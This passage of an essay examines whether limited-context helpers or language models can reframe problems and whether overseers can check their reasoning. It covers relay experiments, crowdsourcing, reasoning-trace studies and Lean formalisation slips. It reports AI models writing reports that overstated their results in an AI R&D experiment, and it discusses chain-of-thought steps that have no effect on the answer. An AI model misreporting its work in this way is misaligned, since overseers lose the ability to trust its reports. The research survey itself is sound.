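None of this depends on the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was about how fast any method could solve 3-SAT. The bounds proved by Dantchev and Riis, by Alekhnovich, and by Liew are theorems about how long proofs must be in particular systems, so a fast algorithm that reasons in another way would not change them. The chessboard puzzle already has such an algorithm. Standard methods for pairing items can treat the black and white squares as two groups and quickly find that two squares have no partner.

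The limit therefore applies to groups that may use only the vocabulary they started with. A coordinator can remove the limit by letting helpers propose definitions and send them to everyone whose work would use them. A checker can easily confirm that "let *z* stand for *x* and *y*" is harmless, but to judge whether the definition is worth having, she would have to see how much it shortens the rest of the proof. Each helper also has to learn the definition before using it, which takes a few seconds for "colour the squares alternately" and perhaps years for calculus.

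## Can people with little context build a reframing together?

A new definition helps a group only if somebody thinks of it and everyone else can learn it in the time they have. Several research teams have tested how well people work together when each has only a few minutes or sees only part of the problem. Ought ran the most direct tests, starting with one that gave each person ten minutes.

### A relay of programmers

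Between September and November 2018, Ought asked programmers to solve problems in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a window for code, then passed both to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an idea and a working program. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and expected the relay to be much slower.

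The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four problems. These are some of the relays:

| Problem | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved, with players building on earlier work |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Not solved, but the players made a lot of progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Not solved, but the answer was wrong by only 0.00000001 |
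| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Not solved, probably because of one faulty line of code |

The last problem is about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The players' program recorded which digits a number had used so far, but the faulty line left out the first digit. The mistake lasted to the end of the chain because the program was too long to search in ten minutes.

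A small test would have exposed the error. The only ten-digit number of this kind is 9876543210, so a correct program counts one, and a program that overlooks the leading 9 should count none. A player could have run that test without reading the code. Ought (2018) lists writing tests among the habits that seemed to help, along with restating the problem in simpler terms and leaving the next player a list of tasks.

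Players solved only four of the 40 problems, but most of the relays were short. Ought counted 281 turns, an average of seven per problem, or about 70 minutes. Some of the problems might have taken one person longer than that. Many players took part only once or twice, and some couldn't have solved the problems alone, so it is hard to tell which failures came from dividing the work. Ought also didn't rigorously compare the relays with people working alone. The 41-player chain is better evidence that short turns make problems harder to solve, because its players had almost seven hours in total.

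One player later recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step. On a problem about primes, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could do without understanding the rest. But an earlier player had to understand the problem well enough to see that the test was needed.

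Wentworth heard a less encouraging story from a participant, who said that the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, supposedly usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. If so, the relay contributed little to those solutions. But this is a second-hand anecdote about at most four successes, and it doesn't fit Prize Strings, where the players did build on each other's work. Before anyone played, Shah had thought that the fifth person to see a 45-minute problem might ignore the first four people's notes and just work out the answer.

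Every relay player could read the whole problem, so the relay tested whether people can manage with little time but not whether they can manage with little context. Any player who had a sudden insight had the original question in view.

### Workers who see only a fragment

Ought's other program, Mosaic, was closer to the tree of helpers in the footbridge example. A participant saw one question but not the rest of the tree, and could answer it or write smaller questions for other people. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each. In six of them, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work.

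One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes. The groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few in the sessions. Ought thought the groups could learn to answer the questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but added that the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part.

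Ought also found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, which may have made the questions needlessly hard. It became more interested in limiting how much people could read and write, for instance to 400 characters of each. This is a better test of what people can do with little context, because they can think about it for as long as they like.

To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit. They answered the subquestions that a group could obviously have divided further, and left the doubtful ones to the other participants. This is a sensible way to study a large tree of subquestions without building all of it, but it depends on someone judging correctly which subquestions are easy. A person who already has the right view of a problem may not notice that a subquestion would be hard for someone who doesn't.

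In March 2019, Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and asked them to compare answers instead. In its example, rather than listing all the nouns in a sentence, a worker decides whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. One is that any interesting task had to be divided into an enormous number of pieces. Another is that if experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use those and divide only the checking, which is often easier. Comparisons also show a model in training how bad an alternative would be, while a record of how people divided a task shows it only one good way to do it.

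These are reasons to put off the question of whether a group can find a reframing, but they don't answer it. In the candle problem, a group may well choose correctly between "glue it with wax" and "stand it on the box", but someone must already have thought of using the box for the group to have that choice.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a music review. One expert was honest and the other was trying to mislead, but neither could lie about what a quotation said or where it appeared. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review, and could ask up to six questions. Each question went to a different judge, who chose between two new answers in the same way.

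These trees grew too large as well. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to follow, as in a debate. Ought hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably, and it went on to test whether people could judge written arguments one step at a time.

The players' strategies matter more for reframing. Ought had expected people to find good ways of dividing questions as they played to win. Players did invent some, but many depended on the game's particular rules or on the texts being music reviews. Ought concluded that developing strategies required long, concentrated work by a few people, preferably ones who knew some probability and logic, and it gave the job to its own staff.

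Ought needed people who understood the whole game to decide how everyone else should play it. This gives some support to Harth's view that choosing the next question is the part of thinking that doesn't divide well. But the players were busy with the game, and Ought doesn't report giving a tree of helpers the separate task of finding better strategies, which is how Christiano would expect a group to find them.

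### When the plan has to change

Crowdsourcing researchers have studied divided work for longer. Their usual method is a workflow, a fixed sequence of small tasks that a coordinator hands out to people online. In 2017, Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine published case studies of 22 workers in six teams that used workflows to develop websites. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from changing the plan when the need arose during the work.

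Suppose one worker writes the text for a village hall's website, a second designs the pages and a third builds them. The third realises that visitors mostly want to book the hall, so the site needs a calendar more than text. She has found a better goal, but the workflow has no step for suggesting it, and the first two workers have finished. People often see a problem differently once they start working on it, so a plan that nobody can revise may waste their insights.

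*Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues) argues that workflows of small tasks suit only goals that are simple and modular enough to plan entirely in advance. It proposes instead organising online workers into roles, teams and hierarchies that can change as the project develops. This is closer to how Byrnes's engineers work, and it has the same drawback for oversight. People can revise the plan because they know what the project is for, so their tasks are no longer self-contained.

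A tree of helpers is more flexible than a workflow, because each person decides which questions to ask after seeing earlier answers. The person building the website could include "visitors want a calendar" in her answer, and the person above her could change the goal. But she would have to know that she could question the goal, and the people above her would have to recognise that her remark mattered more than the answer they had asked for.

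### Passing on the shape of a problem

In one line of research, dividing the work helped people see problems differently. The research uses schemas, which are short descriptions of a problem or solution that leave out the particular objects involved. Jorge Odón, an Argentine car mechanic, knew how to get a loose cork out of an empty bottle by pushing in a plastic bag, inflating it around the cork and pulling. He realised that something similar might help deliver a baby during a difficult birth, and designed a device to do it. Kittur's *Distributed Innovation* uses the device as an example of invention and quotes the World Health Organization as saying that the field had seen no innovation for "almost centuries".

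Odón made the connection himself. Lixiu Yu, Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut wanted to know whether several people could make such connections between them. Wang, in *Distributed Analogical Idea Generation*, lists the four steps of their method, published in 2014: find examples, write schemas, identify new domains and generate new ideas. Applied to Odón's invention, the steps might look like this:

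| Worker | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| First | A request for clever solutions | The trick with the cork and the bag |
| Second | The trick | "To pull out a stuck object, inflate something soft around it and pull" |
| Third | The schema | A list of places where things get stuck, including difficult births |
| Fourth | The schema and one item on the list | A design for a device |

The third worker doesn't need to know about the cork, and the second doesn't need to know about births. In three experiments, Yu, Kittur and Kraut found that this method produced better ideas than showing people examples and asking for new ideas. Although these workers had little context, the schema contained enough of the original insight for someone else to use.

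In this method the first worker brings a solution, which is a big advantage that a group facing an impasse lacks. The cork trick was already somebody's insight, and the group found a new use for it. A coordinator with a particular problem has to start from the problem and find a solution that nobody has yet connected with it.

In a second study, which came closer to testing this, the same researchers gave people a problem and gave some of them a schema of it as well. *Encouraging Abstract Thinking*, a student's notes on the study, reports that people with the schema were better at finding useful analogies that looked different on the surface. In the second experiment, such analogies led to better solutions. *Scaling up analogical innovation with crowds and AI*, a later paper from this line of research, presents spreading the work of analogy across many people and machines as a possible way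 to overcome fixation, the habit of sticking to familiar ideas.

This is the most encouraging evidence for Christiano's first position. A helper who sees only the schema may be less likely to get stuck than one who sees the original problem, because the schema leaves out the details that mislead people.

The result depends on having a good schema, though. In *Yuan Li, Reflection 1*, another student's notes on the second study, Li objects that the study doesn't explain how to get good schemas from crowd workers. In the candle problem, someone who is stuck might write "How can you stick a smooth, waxy object to an upright surface?" This leaves out the candle and the wall but keeps the mistake of trying to stick one to the other, so helpers will suggest kinds of glue. If the question were "How can you hold something up beside a wall?", they would quickly suggest shelves and brackets, but a person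 who could write that has already done much of the reframing.

A coordinator could ask ten people for ten different schemas and send each to a different group. Some of the schemas would probably be vague enough to include the shelf. This is the same kind of search as dropping one assumption after another, but nobody has to list the assumptions, because a vague description can drop several at once. The experiments don't show how many schemas a group would need for a problem on which nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

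### Improving a wheel that nobody understands

A group might also reach a good solution without anyone seeing the problem in a new way. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with a wheel that rolls down a one-metre track. The wheel has four spokes, each with a weight that can sit in any of 12 positions, so there are 20,736 (12⁴) ways to set it up. Its speed depends on how far the weights are from the centre and on whether they start high on one side, which helps the wheel get going.

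Students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries at making the wheel faster and could see the previous student's last two set-ups and results. Average speed on the last try rose from 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, against a maximum possible of about 154. Each student then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5, so the wheels improved with no sign that later students understood them better.

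In 14 more chains, students could also pass on a written theory. These chains improved the wheel about as fast as the others. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and came to understand that factor better and the other one worse. Notes can therefore narrow a search as well as speed it up. For example, a relay player who reads that a problem is "really about primes" may stop looking for anything else.

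Later experiments cast doubt on the finding about understanding. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a French team repeated the experiment with a new, longer test and found that people's understanding rose as the wheels got faster. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran 18 chains of five people in Gothenburg. Wheel speed was again only weakly related to scores on the original test. But the theories people wrote improved over the first four positions in the chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare pictures of wheels after they had practised building them.

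In some of the Gothenburg chains, the experimenters twice asked each person to explain their reasoning during the task. This made no clear difference, which is mildly reassuring for an overseer who wants explanations as the work goes on. But there were only six such chains, and the task didn't require an insight.

Whether or not people in the chains understood the wheel, they had two advantages that the relay players mostly lacked. Every try produced a time, so they could tell whether a change had helped, and they didn't have to read much before making a useful one. Project Euler doesn't show how close a wrong answer is. The wheel experiment is good evidence that people with little context can improve something by small, measured changes.

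The wheel experiment is much weaker evidence about reframing, because the students could only slide four weights along four spokes. They couldn't add a weight, grease the axle or try something other than a wheel. The experimenters had fixed the possible moves, and the chains of students searched within those limits. This kind of search can go wrong. In the nine-dot problem, for example, someone who follows a measure of progress does well for three lines and then fails.

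### A million steps, and one invention

AI agents now make it possible to test much larger divisions of work. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a 2023 review of 107 papers, connects research on crowdsourcing with research on LLM chains. It finds that designers who want creative results from people or language models ask for many different answers, let users guide the work and let its structure adapt.

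In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and his colleagues used language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The models made every move without an error. Each call to a model chose one move, given the current position, the previous move and a rule. The rule was to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. A model can follow this rule without knowing how many moves remain or why the rule works.

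To prevent mistakes, several calls answered the same question until one answer was ahead by a set number of votes, *k*. If each call is right with probability *p* and all the wrong calls agree with one another, the chance of getting every one of *s* moves right is

[1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)]ˢ

Suppose each call is wrong one time in a hundred. Without voting, the group would have almost no chance of making a million correct moves. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. A little extra checking can therefore make a very long chain of reasoning reliable. Ought had also planned to have several people do the same subtask and vote, for the same reason.

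This is a striking result for anyone who worried that errors would build up in a large tree. But it doesn't show much about finding a method, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied one that was known to work, and the only difficulty was following it a million times.

Voting could even make a reframing harder to find. Suppose that 5% of helpers see that the lines in the nine-dot problem can leave the square, and the other 95% all give the same wrong answer. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the same formula gives the right answer about a 1 in 6,860 chance. A group that can test answers doesn't have this problem, because it can keep any answer that works, however unpopular. But "perhaps the lines can go outside" isn't yet a solution, so a coordinator has nothing to test and may be tempted to take a vote.

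*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment in which AI models tried to invent a new way to train AI models. Their results were compared with those of a recent method by human researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which hadn't seen that method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both wrote reports that overstated their results, which would be a serious problem for a coordinator who saw only the reports. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

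The contrast with the Tower of Hanoi suggests that carrying out a known method is much easier to make reliable than inventing one. Epoch AI was testing what the models could invent, not comparing ways of dividing the work, so the contrast doesn't show that division makes invention fail. It also doesn't show that AI systems can't invent methods. Later in October, Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT reported that one of the company's models had found the core algorithm for the paper's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

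### What nobody has isolated

No experiment here measures how limited context affects a group's chance of finding a new representation. To measure that, researchers would need a problem that people who can see all of it get stuck on, then get past by restructuring it. They would also need workers who see only self-contained pieces, and a comparison with one person who has the same total time.

Even that comparison would mix two possible causes of failure. The pieces might be badly chosen, or something might be lost when one person passes well-chosen pieces to another. In July 2018, Ought planned to compare workers who were truly isolated with one person who did the whole breakdown. If the single person succeeded with the same pieces, the problem would be in passing on what each worker had understood. If she failed too, the pieces would be a more likely cause. The relay and the first Mosaic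 sessions didn't include this comparison.

The person who divides the problem also has to be someone who doesn't know the answer. Otherwise she may accidentally give the reframing away in her questions, and the group will appear to have found it.

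## Do language models write down the reframing when it happens?

When a language model solves a problem alone, no coordinator can accidentally give the answer away. The model often writes thousands of words before answering. This text is its chain of thought, and the record of one attempt is a trace. The steps in a trace are short and in ordinary language, so people overseeing the model could check them one at a time. For a reframing, such checks are useful only if the model writes down its change of view and its answer depends on what it wrote.

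### The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, the first highly capable reasoning model whose chains of thought anybody could read. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an early version, R1-Zero, learned by trial and error. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, without first training it on examples of good reasoning. As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer chains of thought and got more answers right. DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", when the model began to reconsider what it had already written, usually with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively".

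When a model writes "Wait" and changes its approach, it sounds like a person who gets stuck on the candle problem and then realizes the box can hold the candle. If models wrote down their reframing, an overseer could search a trace for "Wait" and read what had changed.

Marjanović and colleagues found a less tidy pattern in R1, which usually defines the problem, breaks it down, reaches an interim answer, and then goes back over the problem several times. The early returns often set the problem up in a new way. Later ones mostly repeat set-ups the model has already tried, which the researchers call rumination, and this hinders it from trying new ones. Each problem also had a best range of lengths for the chain of thought, and longer chains were much less accurate. The extra length may not have caused the errors, since an attempt that is already going badly may also run longer.

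Rumination resembles how people who failed the five-square puzzle kept returning to the same positions. It is also easy to see in a trace, because even a helper who didn't understand the mathematics could notice that a model had set up the same equation four times.

### How often the approach changes

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, counted changes of approach in more than a million traces. They trained three open models with the method that DeepSeek had used and saved copies as training progressed. Each copy then attempted the same problems many times, with different amounts of randomness in its output. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, worked on 500 mathematics problems, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free a car. The two larger models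 worked only on mathematics.

Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each trace switched from one approach to another. On the mathematics problems, it agreed well with most human judges. It found a switch in about 6% of all traces. The table shows how accurate the answers were with and without a switch, and includes GPT-4o's own attempts at the mathematics problems.

| Model and problems | Traces with a change | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
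|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), Rush Hour | 14.3% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |

In mathematics, traces in which the model changed approach were much less accurate than those in which it didn't, partly because models change approach more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared the smallest model's attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. Changing approach may not have caused the remaining gap, because a model may do it when an attempt has already gone wrong.

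Of these problems, the crosswords are the closest to the puzzles psychologists use. A cryptic clue has a misleading surface meaning, so the solver has to read it another way. On these clues, traces with a change were twice as accurate as the others. But there were only about 1,000 of them, the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for each clue's difficulty, and it reversed when the output was most random. The test is worth repeating with a model that can solve more than a tenth of the clues.

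The researchers also set a stricter test for an "Aha!" moment. Every earlier version of the model had to have mostly failed on the problem and rarely changed approach. The current version had to do better in attempts where it changed approach than in its attempts overall. Fewer than 2% of samples passed.

This is good evidence that small models rarely correct a failing attempt by visibly changing their approach. It is weaker evidence about DeepSeek-R1, the model the claim was first made about, because the paper gives two incompatible figures for how often R1 changed approach, at most 0.25% of traces in one place and almost 5% in another. The method also relies on signs in the text, such as "wait" or a new plan. It would record no change for a model that read a crossword clue correctly from the start, or for one that dropped a wrong reading without mentioning it.

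### Telling a model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then ran the problems again with an added line telling the model to reconsider and think step by step. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32% to 41%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. On the crosswords the gain was less than half a percentage point, and on Rush Hour there was almost none. So an outside prompt helped where the model's own changes of approach had not, but it helped least on the problems that depend most on seeing something differently.

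Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, studied how models check their own work. They sorted 277,534 steps from nearly 2,000 mathematics traces into 17 kinds, mostly with the help of a language model. DeepSeek-R1 often double-checked an answer after giving it, but these checks corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ, another open model, corrected none of its wrong answers this way and changed three right ones to wrong ones.

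A useful reconsideration identifies why an attempt failed and changes the approach to fit. Chen and colleagues found that this was rare, but they give a clear example from a geometry problem. The problem gave the area of part of a triangle as 288, but the model had calculated an area of only 81 for the whole triangle, using coordinates from the code for the accompanying diagram. The model wrote that these coordinates were only for drawing the diagram and had a different scale, so it shouldn't rely on them, and it started again.

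Here the model wrote down the reframing in one small step. Anybody could check it, because judging whether the coordinates were part of the question requires only that step and the original problem. In many other traces, the model started again without writing down what had been wrong, so a checker would have had nothing to judge.

Some traces contained a new idea but little reason to believe it. In one, the model imperfectly recalled a formula from a different kind of number puzzle, tentatively accepted it, and settled on a wrong answer partly because of the time it had already spent. Guesses and analogies tended to come later in failed traces than in successful ones, which may be a sign of an impasse with no restructuring after it.

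Chen and colleagues also tried to get models to reconsider more effectively. They took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut off each trace after that answer first appeared, and asked the model to explain the failure, consider what would have happened otherwise, and adjust its strategy. The models then solved 43 of the 62. This is a large improvement, but all 62 answers were wrong, so it was always appropriate to ask what had gone wrong. An overseer wouldn't know which answers to question, and the other experiment shows that questioning every answer can spoil some of them.

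Even so, the result gives some support to Christiano's view that a group can ask for a reframing. The request was standard, and a person can send it without knowing the solution. It also asks for the reason behind the change, which gives other people something to check.

### Steps that make no difference to the answer

A model can write a sensible step and then ignore it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested this by making small changes to the numbers in a step, such as adding 2 to each. They made the model answer immediately afterwards and measured how far its confidence in its original answer had moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two movements:

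Score = ½ × (|movement with earlier steps intact| + |movement with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a model is 98% confident in its answer after the real step and 97% confident after an altered one. When the earlier steps are wrong, its confidence is 40% after the real step and 10% after the altered one. The differences are 0.01 and 0.30, so the score is their average, 0.155. The first test alone would suggest that the step hardly mattered, but the second shows that the model can rely on it when the other steps are unreliable.

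Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores close to zero, with a cut-off of 0.005. They tested eleven models with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, the largest model in the study, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps left most of its accuracy intact.

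Some of the decorative steps look like moments of insight. One problem asks for the side of a regular octagon made by cutting the corners off a ten-inch square. The model worked out 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait", calculated the same expression to more decimal places, and got 4.14 again. Every step of this second calculation scored below 0.005.

That example is fairly harmless, because a check that confirms a correct answer shouldn't change it. More worryingly, when the researchers put errors into the earlier steps and left a correct check after them, the model sometimes gave the wrong answer despite the check. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it processed the check made it use the check and recover the right answer in up to about half of these cases. An overseer who read the correct check would have had good reason to trust the answer, even though the answer didn't depend on the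 check.

The scores are less informative about reframings. Because the model has to answer straight after the step, a step that only prepares for later work can score close to zero. On the mutilated chessboard, "colour the squares alternately" doesn't solve anything until somebody counts the colours. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some of the ways a step affects an answer. Their results show that models write many steps they don't need, but they don't show that the written reframings are among those steps.

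*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (September 2026) estimates, at each step of a response, how likely the model is to end up with the right answer. When models used a thinking mode, the share of responses in which this chance was high from the first step to the last rose from 24% to 61%. Nearly all of the increase came from problems on which the chance had never been high. Recoveries partway through contributed very little. The paper concludes that thinking and larger size help mainly because models have effectively solved more problems before the response begins.

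"Effectively solved" may be too strong. A model could have a high chance of success at the start because it can reliably find the right view of the problem while writing, just as someone who knows long division is very likely to divide 7,006 by 31 correctly but still needs to write down the steps. Still, based on the figures, few successes seem to follow the textbook order of getting stuck and then seeing the answer.

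In other cases, the written reasoning hardly affects the answer. The paper describes a test in which a small model answered 100 questions from Scruples, a collection of moral judgements, with a cue such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. Most of the steps the model wrote had no effect on its answer. They would help an overseer about as little as the accounts of Maier's solvers, who described their solution without mentioning the swinging string.

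### Restructuring in the traces of people and models

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They collected 1,346 traces of people thinking aloud about 30 problems and 450 traces from 15 models on the same problems. GPT-4.1 scored each trace for 28 elements of reasoning, including restructuring, as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). The table gives average scores, adjusted for trace length.

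| Element | Models, correct | Models, incorrect | People, correct | People, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Logical coherence | 1.94 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.02 |

Models and people both showed slightly more restructuring when they were right. This is only weak evidence that restructuring helped, because correct traces scored higher on most of the elements. Checking individual steps separated the models' right and wrong answers much more clearly. The models' higher scores don't mean that models reframe problems more often than people do. People thinking aloud leave out steps they find easy, and a model that restates the question at length may get credit for restructuring it. Li and colleagues also didn't choose the problems to make people get stuck.

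The last row matters more to an overseer. When people went wrong, their reasoning usually became less coherent, but the models' reasoning stayed almost as coherent. Checking a model's trace for contradictions therefore gives less warning of a wrong answer than checking a person's.

Li and colleagues also studied the order of steps in a larger collection of 192,000 traces. Models most often began by working forwards from the given facts, but the traces most likely to succeed began by picking out which features of the problem mattered. The researchers turned the successful patterns into written instructions for each type of problem and put them before the question. With these instructions, the five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems such as dilemmas and case studies, while the weakest models lost accuracy overall.

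These instructions work a little like McCaffrey's two questions about parts and uses. Whoever writes them has to know the type of problem, but not the specific problem. They help models represent a problem well at the start, which could make an impasse less likely, but they don't show how a model gets out of one.

### When writing more leads to worse answers

In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues reported tasks on which models became less accurate when they reasoned step by step. Newer models still show this pattern on some questions. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped when a model had to drop a literal reading and work out what somebody meant. Dropping a literal reading is a small reframing, so writing seems to help with restructuring in this case. But on some questions about everyday physics, extended thinking sometimes replaced a correct first answer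 with a wrong one.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe, and that limiting its length reduced the problem. Models also often started from the multiple-choice options and tried to justify one of them. A trace written this way may contain steps that look sound but did not lead the model to its answer.

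Models can also change approach too readily. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which wrong responses to hard problems were about three times as long as right ones and contained about five times as many changes of approach. The changes were therefore more frequent even relative to length. Wang and colleagues think models abandon promising approaches too early. Rumination is the opposite fault. A coordinator would have to ask a ruminating model for a new idea, but tell a model that switches too readily to finish the idea it has. To know which to do, the coordinator would have to judge whether the current approach was promising, which may be as hard as solving the problem.

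### Can a closed chain produce a new view?

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argues that language models don't reliably even make such reframings, and that a closed system, in which models only rework their own earlier output, can't produce them by itself. His example of a reframing is 84 × 25. Someone who sees that 25 is 100 ÷ 4 can turn the problem into 8,400 ÷ 4 and get 2,100 almost immediately.

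He supports this with a theorem about evidence. Call the evidence E and the successive outputs O⁰, O¹, O² and so on. If each output depends only on the one before it and on the model's fixed parameters, then

I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the output reveals about the evidence. The outputs can lose information about the evidence, but they can't regain it without going back to the source.

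The theorem is correct and describes a real risk for a tree of helpers. If the first helper's summary leaves out that the tack box is made of thin card, nobody who reads only summaries can recover that fact. Shin's experiments show a similar loss when copies of GPT-4o debate whether evidence supports a claim. In one form of debate, the models kept 88% of the accuracy they had without debate, but a score for how well the evidence supported their reasoning fell by 43%. When the models had to consult the evidence again each round, the score returned to 98% of its original level. Letting every helper consult the original problem would protect a tree in the same way, but the subtasks would no longer be self-contained.

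The theorem doesn't rule out reframing in a closed chain, because a reframing needn't add any information. In Shin's own example, 8,400 ÷ 4 contains nothing that 84 × 25 lacks, but it is easier to work out. Colouring the chessboard doesn't add information about where the dominoes can go either. If the theorem did rule out reframing, it would also rule out insight in a person alone with a puzzle and no new facts. The experiments don't settle the question, because they tested fact-checking rather than problems that require a new view. The theorem also applies less directly to a single model's chain of thought, since the model can usually still refer to the original question while it writes.

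The discoveries of late 2026 make the broader claim hard to defend. Shin could reply that the Anthropic model behind the 3-SAT algorithm wasn't a closed system if it could run programs and learn from the results. He also leaves open whether current kinds of models can think in a really new way. But the Anthropic model clearly found an approach that people had missed.

Someone with access to everything the model wrote while working on the problem could look for the point where the successful approach first appears, check whether the model gave a reason for trying it, and test whether removing that passage changes the result. This would be a much better test of whether models write down their reframings than counting how often a small model writes "Wait".

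## Would step-by-step checks catch a wrong reframing?

Even if a model writes down its change of view and people check every line, they can still accept a wrong reframing. The lines may answer a different question from the one people asked, or contain a mistake that nobody can find. The new view may also feel so obviously right that the person checking it stops looking for mistakes.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

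Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, contains a short Lean version that looks like this theorem but doesn't require the numbers to be positive. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. If somebody asked an AI system to prove or disprove this version, it could submit the counterexample and Lean would accept it. Every step would be right, but Fermat's theorem would still be true. The mistake is in the reduction claim, that proving or disproving the Lean version does the same for Fermat's theorem, and Lean doesn't check that claim.

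Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon describe a slip like this in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025). They wanted to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős and found that its existing Lean version accidentally allowed one of the numbers to be zero.

In November 2025, the difference between two versions of a question affected a published result. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 on a website that collects Erdős's questions. The problem concerns sums of powers of several numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each power at most once. Erdős asked whether the sums include every whole number from some point on.

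The difficulty depends on whether the powers include 1, which is the zeroth power of every number. If they do, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. Each number is at most one more than the total of those before it, so the sums never leave a gap. For example, the numbers before 9 can make everything up to 17, and adding 9 extends that to 26. The same argument works for every set of numbers covered by the question. If the list leaves out 1, it begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Nothing adds up to 5, 6 or 8, and proving that such gaps eventually stop is much harder.

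Aristotle proved the easier version, which includes 1, and Lean checked the proof. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explains where the two versions came from. Erdős and three co-authors asked the harder one in a 1996 paper. The easier one appeared under Erdős's name alone in two collections in 1997. Bloom suggests that Erdős may have meant the harder version both times and miswritten it, but calls this pure speculation. So the proof is correct and answers a question Erdős wrote down, but perhaps not the one he wanted answered. Somebody had to know the 1996 paper to notice the discrepancy.

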